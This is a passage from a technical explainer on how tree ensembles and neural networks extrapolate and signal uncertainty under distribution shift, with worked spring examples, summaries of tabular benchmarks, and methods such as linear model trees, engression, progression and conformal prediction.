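| Voting in presidential elections | Southern states of the US | 37,548 | 4,694 |

Loza and colleagues measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The shift gaps ranged from 0.003 to 0.060 and were largest for blood lead and smallest for voting. Two of the models, TabFM and LimiX, have no voting results because of the computation required. The researchers conclude that every model got worse under shift, although their comparison by type of pretraining data also includes slightly negative gaps.

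These gaps in ROC-AUC are not directly comparable with the larger drop in accuracy that boosted trees showed in the original TableShift study, which was 22.6 points on the loan task. If borrowers who repay become rarer but the distribution of scores among repayers and among defaulters stays the same, accuracy can fall sharply while ROC-AUC does not change. Loza and colleagues tested no tree ensembles or ordinary neural networks, so their results cannot show whether foundation models are more robust than either.

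Models that scored higher on ordinary data generally also scored higher on shifted data, in line with the 2023 findings. The loan task fits this pattern less well, because the nine models scored between 0.70 and 0.74 on ordinary data but differed more on shifted data, where the score of a model called Mitra fell the most. But the ordinary test set has only 278 rows. If half the cases were positive, a ROC-AUC near 0.72 would have a standard error of about 0.03 from sampling alone, which is half the largest gap in the study.

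### Why flat trees and sloping networks seldom decide the ranking

Whether a model's predictions stay flat or continue a slope matters for only some kinds of change in the data. In the spring example, if a new workshop used the same weights from 1 to 10 in different proportions, the tree and the network would both remain accurate. If the spring weakened and stretched 4 millimetres per unit instead of 3, both would predict a stretch of 15 millimetres at a weight of 5, when the true stretch would be 20. The two models' predictions would differ only for weights above 10.

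Gardner and colleagues expect almost every real shift to combine, in unknown proportions, changes in the inputs, in the mix of outcomes, and in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. Two models that fitted the old data equally well will make similar mistakes if most new inputs resemble the training data, or if most of the loss in accuracy comes from a changed relationship.

The form of the data also reduces the effect of a model's slope outside the training range. Many columns in the TableShift tasks hold coded answers to survey questions. An answer coded from 1 to 5 cannot fall outside the training range if all five codes appear in the training data, though it can still occur in a new combination with other answers. Every TableShift task has a yes-or-no target, so a steep slope affects accuracy only if it moves the score across the decision threshold.

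In an exploratory analysis, Gardner and colleagues tried to separate changed inputs from changed relationships. Neither measure was clearly related to the shift gap. But the models' predictions changed more on tasks where the inputs changed more, with a correlation of 0.99. They therefore suggest that changed inputs may explain most of the shift gap that isn't explained by ordinary accuracy and the mix of outcomes.

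That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. A trained model's predictions depend only on its inputs, so they would follow the inputs in this way even if a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes had caused most of the errors.

### Temporal shift and the most recent data

For TabReD, Rubachev and colleagues assembled eight datasets from industrial applications, including house prices, loan defaults and delivery times, and tested models on the latest part of each. Boosted trees and simple networks that first expand each number into several learned values performed best on average. More complex networks did worse, though many had beaten simpler ones in earlier benchmarks. XGBoost's lead over the networks was also smaller when the data were split by time rather than at random.

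Some of the apparent differences between architectures came from how TabReD split the data from before the test period. Developers normally set aside part of that data as a validation set, which they use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Suppose the data run from January to October and the test covers November and December. TabReD's method would train on roughly January to August and validate on September and October, so the model would never learn from the two months most like the test period.

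Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept the test data in the future but split the earlier data randomly between training and validation. In the example, the model could then train on some rows from every month up to October. Test accuracy improved across the methods, and it improved most for networks that predict by retrieving similar training rows. These networks have a direct reason to benefit, since their predictions depend on which rows they can retrieve. They had fallen behind the tree ensembles under the original split, and the new ranking was closer to the usual one on data without a shift.

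The random division made results less stable from run to run. Cai and Ye therefore designed a time-based division with a shorter gap between the training data and the test period. It performed about as well as the random one and was more stable.

*Beyond IID* reports that random validation splits did worse on temporal and grouped tasks, which seems to be the opposite result. But it divided the earlier data into blocks of time, trained a separate model with each block left out and averaged the models' predictions, so most of the models learned from the latest block. The two studies are compatible if the higher accuracy comes from training on recent data, however developers choose their settings.

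### More data from the past

Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, tested whether more training data would favour one family under shift. They used eight datasets, seven with tests on later dates and one with tests on new search queries. For each, they increased the training set from 10,000 rows to as many as ten million while keeping the test set fixed. Boosted trees and ordinary networks improved at similar rates. For each dataset and method, they described the error after training on N rows with the curve

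E(N) = a · (N / 10,000)^(−b) + c.

Here c is the error that more data cannot remove, a is the removable error at 10,000 rows, and b sets how quickly that removable error shrinks. For a weather forecasting task, b was 0.18, so each doubling of the data cut the removable error by about 12 percent. On seven of the eight datasets, giving every method the same b barely worsened the fit, provided a and c could differ between methods. Foundation models varied more, and recent versions gained more consistently from extra context than earlier ones.

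The two families did differ when developers chose settings using validation data that didn't resemble the test data. Rubachev and colleagues tuned an ordinary network and LightGBM twice, once on validation data from the training period and once on data closer to the test conditions. The choice made little difference with small training sets. From about a million rows, tuning on data from the training period could make a model more accurate on that period but less accurate on the later test data. The network's test accuracy fell especially far for weather, flight delays and restaurant cooking times, while LightGBM's usually just improved less or fell slightly. When the validation data resembled the test data, both models' test accuracy generally held steady or improved as the training set grew.

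Extra capacity seems to be part of the reason. Rubachev and colleagues trained 95,700 networks with different sizes and settings. On ordinary test data, larger networks did better on almost every dataset, and their advantage grew with the amount of training data. On shifted test data, increasing the size beyond about 100,000 parameters brought little or no consistent gain. A developer who looks only at ordinary accuracy would therefore keep choosing larger networks that do not consistently predict later data better.

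These results limit how far we can trust the correlation from TableShift. Across many tasks and methods, models that do better on ordinary data tend to do better on shifted data, but within a single task, adding data can improve performance on one kind of data and worsen it on the other.

The accuracy of foundation models can decline in the same way. In another experiment, Rubachev and colleagues strengthened the shift by restricting the training data. For flight delays, they trained only on flights from March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and tested on flights from 2024. They gave TabPFN v3.5 between 5,000 and 40,000 labelled flights from 2023 as additional context, but used the same flights only to choose the settings of an ordinary network. The extra flights made TabPFN more accurate, but its accuracy on 2024 still began to fall as they added more flights from 2020. The network's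 accuracy was generally more stable, and choosing its settings with 5,000 flights from 2023 worked about as well as with 40,000.

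## Can either kind of model be made to extrapolate better?

Both tree ensembles and neural networks can extrapolate better if engineers change the data or the model to build in a correct assumption about how the target behaves beyond the training data. If the assumption is wrong, the predictions can be much worse than the constant that an ordinary tree ensemble would predict.

### Changing the data

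Suppose a shop's sales rose by 3 each year, from 3 in year 1 to 30 in year 10. The numbers are the same as in the spring table, with years in place of weights, so a bagged forest that predicts sales from the year gives about 28.5 for year 20. A forest trained on the yearly changes instead predicts 3 in every leaf, because every change in the data is 3. Adding ten predicted changes to the last known value gives 30 + 10 × 3 = 60, which continues the trend.

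The forest still cannot predict outside the range of its training targets, but the targets are now yearly changes in sales. If those changes had varied between 2 and 4, the forecast for h years ahead would lie between 30 + 2h and 30 + 4h. For year 20 that is 50 to 70, and the interval widens with each further year. If sales stop growing after year 10, the forecast of 60 for year 20 is off by 30, while the forest trained on sales levels is off by only 1.5.

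Ratios suit a series that grows by a steady percentage. If yearly sales are 100, 110 and 121, each value is 1.1 times the one before, so a forest trained on ratios predicts 121 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 314, ten years later. The largest yearly change so far is 11, so a forest trained on changes can predict at most 121 + 10 × 11, or 231, for the same year. Choosing between changes and ratios means making an assumption about how the series grows.

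Forecasters often remove the trend and the seasonal pattern with a separate model, train boosted trees on what remains, and add the two forecasts together. März and Rasul (2024) write in *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* that this approach is less suitable for series without a clear trend or seasonal pattern, that it becomes hard to maintain across many series, and that the separate trend models cannot learn from one another.

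Engineers can also transform the inputs so that new cases fall inside the old range, as climate modellers do with humidity. Suppose a workshop has measured only springs of stiffness 1, under weights from 1 to 10, and needs to predict the stretch of a spring twice as stiff under a weight of 12. A tree cannot split on stiffness, which never varied in the data, and predicts 30 millimetres. If the engineer replaces both inputs with weight divided by stiffness, the new case has the value 6, and a fully grown tree predicts the correct 18. This requires knowing that only the ratio matters. It also does not help with a weight of 20 on the old spring, because that ratio is still outside the range.

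### Linear models in the leaves

A linear model tree fits a linear regression to the examples in each leaf instead of averaging their targets. On the spring table, a tree with a single leaf fits the line 3x and predicts 60 at a weight of 20. This assumes that the slope among a leaf's examples continues beyond them.

That slope can depend on very few examples. Loh, Chen and Zheng (2007), in *Extrapolation Errors in Linear Model Trees*, fitted a tree with curves in its leaves to professors' salaries at 694 US colleges. In one leaf, two colleges with unusually many full professors bent the curve downwards at its right-hand end. Deleting those colleges would have been a mistake, because their figures were correct. Large public colleges typically do not pay very high salaries.

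Loh and colleagues tested four ways to limit such errors:

- Clip the prediction to the range of the targets in the leaf.
- Clip it to that range widened by a tenth of its width at each end.
- Clip it to the range of all the training targets.
- Move the input to the nearest point of the box that encloses the leaf's training inputs, and predict for that point.

On the spring table with one leaf, the widened range gives 32.7 at a weight of 20, and the other three rules give 30. Each rule therefore removes most or all of the extrapolation that the linear leaf added.

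Across 52 real datasets and seven kinds of leaf model, these rules seldom increased the mean squared error, and never by more than one or two percent. They helped most with cubic curves. But on 46 of the datasets, the test data were a random half of the same table. Loh and colleagues also proved that if the true relationship is linear, any harm from clipping disappears as the training set grows. The proof assumes that test inputs come from the training distribution, so it does not apply when the inputs shift. For example, a prediction clipped to the training range stays at 30 for a weight of 20, however many weights between 1 and 10 the workshop measures.

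Raymaekers, Rousseeuw and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Linear Model Trees by PILOT*, set a looser limit. At each node, their program chooses one feature and one of five shapes: a constant, a line, a step, a bent line or two separate lines. It picks the combination with the lowest value of

n · log(RSS / n) + v · log(n),

where n is the number of examples in the node, RSS is the sum of their squared errors, and v rises from 1 for a constant to 7 for two separate lines. The nodes below fit the remaining errors, and the final prediction is the sum along the path. The program clips predictions to an interval with the same centre as the training targets but three times as wide. For the spring table, this interval runs from −24 to 57, so this rule alone would let the line continue up to a weight of 19 and then hold it at 57. PILOT also has a second truncation rule, meant to prevent large errors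 on new inputs.

The stochastic threshold model trees of Numata and Tanaka also have linear leaves, but the program draws each threshold from a normal distribution centred on the midpoint between two neighbouring training values. In most of their experiments, the standard deviation is a tenth of the gap, so for neighbouring values of 4 and 7, the thresholds have a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The ensemble outputs the median of its trees' predictions, so a few leaves with extreme slopes have little influence.

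Numata and Tanaka justify the linear leaves by pointing out that many physical and chemical properties only rise or only fall as an input increases. They tested the method on the water solubility of 1,290 compounds, using a separate program to identify test compounds unlike the training data. The method was notably more accurate for one compound but showed no significant improvement overall.

### Linear fits with a forest's weights

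A local linear forest keeps the weights that an ordinary forest gives to its training examples, but uses them to fit a line instead of an average. In its simplest form, with one feature, it chooses the slope a and the value c that minimise

w₁(x)[y₁ − c − a(x₁ − x)]² + … + wₙ(x)[yₙ − c − a(xₙ − x)]²,

and predicts c. The examples in the spring table all lie on the line 3x, so the fitted value at a weight of 20 is 60. The method assumes that the trend among the most influential examples continues in a straight line, so it falls behind when the true relationship curves upwards.

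*Extrapolated Random Tree for Regression* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses "extrapolation" in a different sense, to mean estimating what a leaf would predict if it shrank to a single point. The program shrinks the leaf towards the new input in several steps, averages the targets at each size, fits a curve to the averages, and takes the curve's value at size zero. Extrapolated random trees are not designed for inputs outside the training data.

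Suppose the target is 3x and x = 2 lies in a leaf that runs from 1 to 9, with many evenly spread training examples. The average target over the whole leaf is 15. Shrunk to half its size around x = 2, the leaf runs from 1.5 to 5.5 and the average is 10.5. Plotted against leaf size, a straight line through these two averages reaches 6 at size zero, the correct answer. The method replaces the leaf's constant with a more precise local estimate, assuming the target is smooth. At x = 20, the shrunken leaves would soon contain no training examples.

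### Trees that output the parameters of a forecasting model

Instead of predicting sales directly, März and Rasul's boosted trees predict the parameters of a standard forecasting model. In the simplest case, the forecast is

yₜ = θ(xₜ) · yₜ₋₁,

where yₜ₋₁ is the previous value and the trees choose θ from features such as the type of shop and the month. Boosting needs only the slope and curvature of the loss with respect to whatever the trees output, so it can fit θ in the same way as it fits an ordinary prediction. With squared error and no penalty on the leaf values, a single tree starting from θ = 0 gives each leaf the sum of yₜ · yₜ₋₁ divided by the sum of yₜ₋₁². For sales of 100, 110 and 121, that is 24,310 / 22,100 = 1.1.

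The trees' output, θ, still levels off on unfamiliar features, but the forecast can keep changing. With θ fixed at 1.1, sales of 121 grow to about 314 in ten steps and keep growing without limit. At 0.9, they shrink towards zero. The method assumes that the forecasting model has the right form and that a new shop or season behaves like the training examples in its leaf.

### Gaussian processes in the leaves

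The trees in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* split on weighted sums of features instead of single features, and use two kinds of prediction in each leaf. Near the leaf's training examples, the prediction is their average target. Further away, it shifts smoothly to that of a Gaussian process fitted to the same examples. The weight on the Gaussian process is

1 / (1 + e^(−(d − τ)/T)),

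where d is the distance from the centre of the leaf's examples, adjusted for how widely they spread in each direction. The threshold τ sets where the two predictions have equal weight, and T sets how gradual the change is.

The kernel encodes an assumption about how similar the targets of two inputs should be. Adding a linear term to the kernel lets predictions far from the data continue a slope instead of returning to a fixed value.

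The extrapolation test used the function 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ with a little noise. The trees were trained on inputs between 0 and 1, and the hardest test set had inputs between 1.3 and 2. Before noise, the function is at most 6 on the training inputs but ranges from 7.8 to 12 on that test set, so a tree with constant leaves could not predict it correctly. The version with Gaussian processes had a much lower error. Because the test used a single linear function, it shows only that the method can help when a trend continues.

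On 20 ordinary datasets, the version with Gaussian processes was more accurate on 14, less accurate on five and tied on one. These results probably overstate its accuracy somewhat, because the researchers chose between two kernels for each test set by comparing their errors on that set.

### Progression

A curved relationship can become nearly straight at the edge of the data if we measure both variables by how rare their values are. If y always increases with x and there is no noise, the x value that only 1 percent of examples exceed corresponds to the y value that only 1 percent exceed, whatever the shape of the curve.

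Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, turn this observation into a method with four steps:

1. Replace each input and target with the value that is equally rare under a Laplace distribution, a symmetric distribution with exponential tails. A value that one example in 1,000 exceeds becomes about 6.2.
2. Beyond the bulk of the data, estimate rarity with a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard formula for the tails of distributions.
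3. Use a forest's weights to fit a line for the median on the new scale.
4. Convert the line's prediction back to the original units.

The last step can turn a straight line into a steep curve, depending on the estimated tail of the target. The method assumes that the median is close to linear on the new scale for extreme inputs and that the old relationship between input and target still holds. Buriticá and Engelke show that many common models satisfy the linearity assumption, as long as the noise does not produce extreme values much more often than the signal does.

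The guarantee is that relative error shrinks to zero as the method starts extrapolating from increasingly extreme values. An error of 1 percent can still be large in absolute terms if the target is large. The theorem also assumes that the training distribution has no upper limit for inputs or targets, so it does not apply to a spring table whose weights can only lie between 1 and 10.

With several features, the method must also assume that the target is a sum of separate effects. It then extrapolates each effect in turn.

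### Engression

In some cases, the noise in the training data reveals what happens beyond the training range. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, compare two models:

Y = g(X) + η and Y = g(X + η),

where g is the unknown function and η is random noise. When the noise comes after g, responses recorded at x = 10 scatter around g(10) and contain no information about g(11). When the noise comes before g, some of the responses at x = 10 are values of g at 11 or 12.

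For example, let g(x) = x² for positive x, let the noise added to x have a median of zero, and suppose the training inputs end at 10. The median response at x = 10 is 100. At x = 9, a response exceeds 100 only if the noise exceeds 1. If that happens 20 percent of the time, then 20 percent of the responses at x = 10 exceed g(11). An analyst can therefore find g(11) = 121 from the 80th percentile of the responses at x = 10, without any example at x = 11. If the noise never exceeds 2, the data contain no information about g beyond 12.

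This reasoning needs g to be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, so that the most extreme noise produces the most extreme responses. It also needs the whole distribution of responses, which training for the average discards. Engression therefore trains a neural network that takes x and some random numbers and outputs a possible response Ŷ. For each observed y, the loss is

E|Ŷ − y| − ½ · E|Ŷ − Ŷ′|,

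where Ŷ′ is a second output for the same x with fresh random numbers. The first term favours outputs close to the observed response, and the second favours outputs that differ from one another. The average loss is lowest only when the outputs have the same distribution as the real responses.

More noise helps engression, because the responses then contain information from further outside the training range. If the noise is instead added after g is applied, the responses don't contain this information. Shen and Meinshausen show that, for certain quadratic models, engression then extrapolates in a straight line.

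### A simulation where the standard forest did worst

Buriticá and Engelke compared an ordinary random forest, a local linear forest, engression and progression on data from the formula

Y = sign(X₁) · 4√|X₁| + X₂³/20 + noise.

The researchers trained each method on 1,000 examples, then changed the test inputs by shifting the average of X₂, spreading both inputs more widely, or making them correlated. The ordinary forest had the largest error in all three tests. The local linear forest was considerably better, engression was better still, and progression was the most accurate.

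Constant predictions were unlikely to do well on this formula, because the contribution of X₂ rises from 50 to 400 as X₂ rises from 10 to 20. The formula also has no plateau where a forest could have done well, and it is a sum of separate effects, as the version of progression for several features assumes. Buriticá and Engelke tried a second formula with five features, two of which interact, which broke progression's assumption. Progression and engression still did better than both forests overall, but the ranking changed with how well each method's assumption matched the formula. When the shift affected a feature with a strong linear effect, the local linear forest also had a fairly low error, and engression was the most accurate on shifts of the average.

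### Transformed outputs and known structure in networks

Because a ReLU network extrapolates in a straight line, engineers can help it by choosing a scale on which the true relationship is also straight. Suppose a colony of bacteria doubles every hour, from 2 cells after one hour to 1,024 after ten. The base-2 logarithm of the count rises by 1 each hour. A network that has learned this slope predicts 20 at hour 20, which converts back to 1,048,576 cells. That is correct if the doubling continues, but too high by a factor of 1,024 if the colony stopped growing at 1,024 cells. Converting back also magnifies small errors. A slope of 1.01 instead of 1 after hour 10 makes the predicted count at hour 20 7 percent too high.

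Shen and Meinshausen point out that engression in effect learns such a transformation from the data. If g is invertible, Y = g(X + η) is the same as g⁻¹(Y) = X + η, so the transformed target is linear in X. Choosing a transformation by hand becomes impractical when there are many inputs and outputs.

A known physical law can also be built into a network, just as the minimum operation needed for shortest paths can be built into a graph network. For the spring, an engineer could multiply the weight by a number that the network computes from the temperature. If the network outputs 3 at 20 degrees, the model predicts 60 millimetres at a weight of 20. At any fixed temperature, the prediction is then proportional to the weight, which is wrong if the spring hits a stop, and the network can still output a bad value at 600 degrees.

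If we know only that the stretch never decreases with weight, we can use non-negative connection weights and increasing activation functions throughout the network. If such a network fits the table exactly, it must predict a stretch of at least 30 at a weight of 20. But 30, 60 and 1,000 all satisfy this condition, so the constraint determines the direction of the trend but not its size. Boosting programs offer the same constraint, as März and Rasul note, but a tree ensemble can satisfy it and still stay constant beyond its last threshold.

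### Following a trend or keeping a limit

The table compares three predictions for the spring, with and without a stop at 30 millimetres. The middle prediction follows the line but never exceeds 57, the upper limit of PILOT's clipping interval.

| Prediction beyond the data | Error at 20, no stop | Error at 100, no stop | Error at 20, stop | Error at 100, stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 30 | 30 | 270 | 0 | 0 |
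| Line up to 57 | 3 | 243 | 27 | 27 |
| Unlimited line | 0 | 0 | 30 | 270 |

If a stop limits the true stretch, an unclipped prediction's error grows without bound as the weight increases, while the clipped line's error never exceeds 27. If there is no stop, the clipped line is nearly right at a weight of 20 but almost as wrong as the constant at a weight of 100. Clipping therefore helps for a moderate distance beyond the data, and that distance depends on how wide the engineer makes the interval.

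A random validation set can't be used to choose between the three, because they agree exactly on every weight from 1 to 10. Holding out the end of the range is a harder test. A tree trained on weights from 1 to 7 predicts 21 millimetres for weights of 8, 9 and 10, with errors of 3, 6 and 9, while a line makes no error. This is good evidence that the line can follow a trend that the tree misses. But the test would give the same result for a spring with a stop at 30 millimetres, because the stop has no effect until the weight exceeds 10.

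Knowledge of the subject can provide a limit that never makes predictions less accurate. Salaries cannot be negative, so raising a negative prediction to zero always brings it closer to the true salary. Capping predictions at the highest salary in the training data could make them less accurate, because another college may pay more.

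## Do the models signal that an input is unfamiliar?

Neither tree ensembles nor neural networks reliably signal that an input is unfamiliar. A ReLU classifier usually becomes more confident as an input moves far from the training data, while a tree's confidence stays where it was at the edge of the data. Prediction intervals for numerical targets often fail in similar ways. Disagreement among several models trained on the same data is a better warning, but it fails on some datasets for both families.

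### Why a ReLU classifier grows more confident with distance

A neural network classifier computes a score fₖ for each class k and converts the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = e^(fₖ) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K)).

A classifier's confidence is the largest probability it assigns to any class. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for almost every input x, a ReLU network's confidence at the scaled input tx approaches 100 percent as t grows.

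The proof uses the fact that the network's outputs become straight lines along any ray. Beyond the last kink, each score has the form

fₖ(tx) = sₖt + cₖ,

where the slope sₖ depends on the class and the direction. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of every other class in proportion to t, so its probability approaches 1. The theorem assumes that no two classes have scores that depend on the input in exactly the same way within any linear region of the network. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition that a normally trained network would hardly ever violate.

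Suppose a workshop trains a network on weights from 1 to 10 to predict whether a weight will permanently damage a spring. Suppose also that, beyond the last kink, the score for "damaged" exceeds the score for "undamaged" by 0.5x − 2, where x is the weight. At a weight of 10, the difference is 3 and the network's confidence in "damaged" is 95 percent. At 20, the difference is 8 and the confidence is 99.97 percent, although the workshop has never tested a weight above 10.

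Engineers often correct overconfidence by dividing all the scores by a constant, called the temperature. With a temperature of 10, the lead at a weight of 100 falls from 48 to 4.8, but the confidence is still 99.2 percent and keeps rising with the weight. Rejecting low-confidence predictions does not catch these inputs either, because the model's confidence on them is high.

The theorem only applies to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, and on unfamiliar images networks' predictions often move towards the optimal constant solution instead. The theorem is more relevant to tabular data, where values such as incomes and weights can be far larger than any in the training data.

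A radial basis function network gives the classes nearly equal probabilities far from its training data, because it adds up bumps centred on the training examples and every bump is close to zero there. Hein and colleagues trained ReLU networks to give the classes equal probabilities on noise images and on versions of those images altered to make the network as confident as possible. The networks also became less confident on unrelated image datasets, and remained about as accurate on their original task. When trained on the noise images alone, the networks still classified some images very similar to the noise with high confidence.

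### Why a tree's confidence stays the same

A classification tree uses the share of each class among the training examples in a leaf as its predicted probability. If the leaf for the highest weights holds 40 damaged springs and no undamaged ones, the tree predicts a 100 percent probability of damage at weights of 11, 20 and a million. If the leaf holds 30 damaged and 10 undamaged springs, the predicted probability is 75 percent at all three weights.

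The tree's confidence therefore depends on how mixed the classes were at the edge of the data, not on how far away the input is. Some programs add an imaginary example of each class to every leaf, which would lower the first prediction to 41/42, or about 98 percent, but that figure would also be the same at every distance.

Forests average the class shares of their trees, and boosted classifiers convert the sum of their leaf values to a probability. In both, the probabilities stop changing once an input has passed every threshold. Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020) observed this for boosted trees in *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, using a simulated classification task. The trees extended their behaviour at the boundary of the data into the regions outside.

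### Allowing for uncertainty in the network's weights

A Bayesian network keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, studied two-class networks whose weights have a Gaussian distribution. To a good approximation, the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−|z|)), with

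z(x) = f(x) / √(1 + (π/8) · v(x)).

Here f(x) is the lead of one class over the other, and v(x) is the variance of that lead due to uncertainty about the weights. Far from the data, f(x) and the square root of v(x) both grow in proportion to distance. Their ratio approaches a constant, so the confidence approaches a limit below 100 percent.

In the spring example, suppose the slope of 0.5 is uncertain and the −2 is known. If the slope has a standard deviation of s, then v(x) = s²x², and the confidence is:

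| Standard deviation of the slope | Weight of 10 | 20 | 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary network) | 95% | 99.97% | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 87% | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 78% | 82% | 83% |

In this example, the confidence still rises with distance. The theorem guarantees a limit below 100 percent, but the limit can be 98 percent, and the theorem does not make the predicted class more likely to be correct. More uncertainty about the weights lowers the limit, but it also lowers the confidence on familiar inputs, and Kristiadi and colleagues warn that too much makes a network underconfident on them.

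The method takes little computation because the guarantee holds even if only the last layer's weights are treated as uncertain. Engineers can add this uncertainty to a network they have already trained. With this approximation, the more probable class stays the same for every input, so accuracy does not change. The theory covers two classes, but Kristiadi and colleagues found similar benefits in experiments with more.

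### How models produce prediction intervals

When the target is a number, a model can output an interval to indicate uncertainty. A 95 percent interval should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. This intended percentage is called the nominal coverage, and the percentage of true values that actually fall inside their intervals is called the coverage.

A quantile forest uses a forest's weights on the training targets to find the values that cut off their lowest and highest 2.5 percent. For the bagged forest from the spring table, the interval between these values runs from 21 to 30 millimetres, both at a weight of 20 and at a weight of 1,000. The interval just contains the true stretch if the spring hits a stop at 30 millimetres. Without a stop, it misses by 30 millimetres at a weight of 20.

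Boosting programs can train a separate model for each end of the interval. NGBoost instead uses boosted trees to predict the average and standard deviation of a normal distribution. In both cases, the ends of the interval, like the prediction, stop changing beyond the last threshold.

Conformal methods measure a model's errors on examples held back from training. If 95 percent of those errors are at most 2 millimetres, the simplest version gives every prediction an interval of plus or minus 2 millimetres. A single tree's interval at a weight of 20 would then run from 28 to 32 millimetres. For any model, the method guarantees that each interval has at least a 95 percent chance of containing the true value, provided that the held-back examples and the new inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. New inputs outside the training range break this condition.

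An ensemble of networks contains several networks trained from different random starting weights, each of which predicts an average μ and a variance σ². The ensemble's variance is

(average of the σ² values) + (variance of the μ values).

The second term measures disagreement. At a weight of 20, the two networks described earlier, which both fit the spring table perfectly, predict 60 and 36 millimetres. Their average is 48 and their standard deviation is 12, so disagreement alone gives an interval from about 24 to 72. This interval contains the true stretch with or without a stop. But at a weight of 11 both networks predict 33, so the term is zero and gives no warning.

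With a standard kernel, a Gaussian process's intervals widen with distance from the training inputs until they reach a maximum. The kernel also determines how quickly they widen, and the training data contain little information about whether that rate is fast enough.

### Coverage in an engineering benchmark

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, using prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time. They tuned every method only on data from the original conditions, then tested it on three kinds of data. One was an ordinary random split. Another, the soft shift, favoured one end of an important variable, such as the temperature at a power plant, but overlapped with the training data.

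For five datasets, the hard shift moved that variable entirely outside its training range. For the other two, the test data came from jet engines with a new type of fault and from an air quality sensor in its first winter. These inputs overlapped with the training data, but their relationship to the target had changed.

The table gives average coverage over the seven datasets for eight of the methods. Width is the average interval width under hard shift, as a share of the target's full range.

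| Method | Ordinary | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Ensemble of networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Conformal boosted quantiles | 96% | 91% | 56% | 31% |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 55% | 26% |
| Boosted quantiles | 81% | 81% | 48% | 25% |
| Conformal boosted trees, constant width | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
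| NGBoost | 88% | 81% | 40% | 15% |

Under hard shift, every method that always gave an interval fell well short of 95 percent coverage. Lawal and colleagues also scored the intervals on width and coverage together and found no consistent ranking of the methods (p = 0.63), but seven datasets are too few to rule out a real difference.

The tree methods failed most clearly on inputs beyond the training range. On a dataset about heating buildings, the models were trained on designs with window areas of up to 25 percent of floor area and tested on designs with 40 percent. Coverage was 2 percent for quantile forests, boosted quantiles and NGBoost, 3 percent for the constant-width conformal trees and 4 percent for conformal boosted quantiles. The conformal step used errors measured where the trees were accurate, so it widened the intervals far too little. In one run, for example, two of the tree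 methods predicted an average heating load of 22.8, the value they had learned at 25 percent, when the observed average was 25.4. The ensemble of networks continued the trend and predicted 24.5.

On a dataset of yacht hull resistance at higher speeds, every tree-based method had 0 percent coverage. Resistance rises steeply at those speeds, while the trees' predictions and intervals stayed constant. But no method was usable on this dataset, and even the conformal Gaussian process covered only 32 percent.

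Under hard shift, the methods with the most accurate predictions did not have the best interval coverage. The three methods with the smallest average errors were all tree methods, but their coverage was only 40 to 55 percent. The ensemble of networks had average errors about twice as large, but its wider intervals gave it a higher coverage of 60 percent.

The widths of the networks' intervals also tracked the size of their errors more closely. Under hard shift, the median correlation between the two was 0.65 for the ensemble of networks, compared with about 0.22 for the quantile forest and boosted quantiles. The ensemble ranked its riskier predictions fairly well but understated the risk. If a model's errors are always twice what its intervals allow for, doubling the widths fixes the problem. Finding the right factor to widen by may require labelled examples from the new conditions, and Lawal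 and colleagues did not test whether a factor chosen on the old data would work.

A Gaussian process with a default kernel covered every test point on a ship-engine dataset, but its intervals were twice as wide as the target's whole range, too wide to be useful. When Lawal and colleagues chose the kernel using the original data, coverage fell to 80 percent on the ship-engine data but rose from 8 to 48 percent on the heating data. Tuning on the original data therefore did not identify which kernel would work under hard shift.

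### Refusing to give an interval

Weighted conformal prediction, one of the methods in the benchmark, can return an infinite interval, in effect giving no answer. It trains a classifier to distinguish the new inputs from the training inputs, then gives more weight to held-back examples that resemble the new input. If too few examples resemble it, the interval is infinite. The classifier works much like a novelty detector, a separate model that tests whether an input resembles the training data. Climate modellers have also used novelty detectors.

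On the five datasets with inputs beyond the training range, the method returned no interval for 98 percent of queries. This was correct, because the held-back examples contained no information about errors in the new region. But on a dataset about the strength of older concrete, it returned intervals for 3 percent of queries, and only 67 percent of those intervals contained the true value.

The method can decline too often when the data overlap. Under soft shift it refused 76 percent of queries on the small yacht dataset, because weighting left only as much information as about seven held-back examples would provide. When Lawal and colleagues repeated the soft-shift tests with the exact weights instead of the classifier's estimates, refusals became slightly more common, so better estimates would not have solved the problem.

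Comparing new inputs with the training inputs also cannot reveal a change in how inputs relate to the output, such as the winter change in the relationship between the air quality sensor's readings and the true carbon monoxide level. In one run, the Gaussian process's prediction intervals contained the true level for 93 to 97 percent of held-out hours from before December, but only 69 to 74 percent from December to March.

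### When trees agree and are wrong

Disagreement among models can separate two reasons for doubt. Suppose two classifiers both give a spring a 50 percent chance of damage. They agree that the outcome is hard to predict. If one gives 100 percent and the other 0, the average is also 50 percent, but now the models disagree about what the data imply. A common measure of this disagreement is

H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

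where H is entropy, which for two classes is largest at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100 percent. Measured in bits, the disagreement is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

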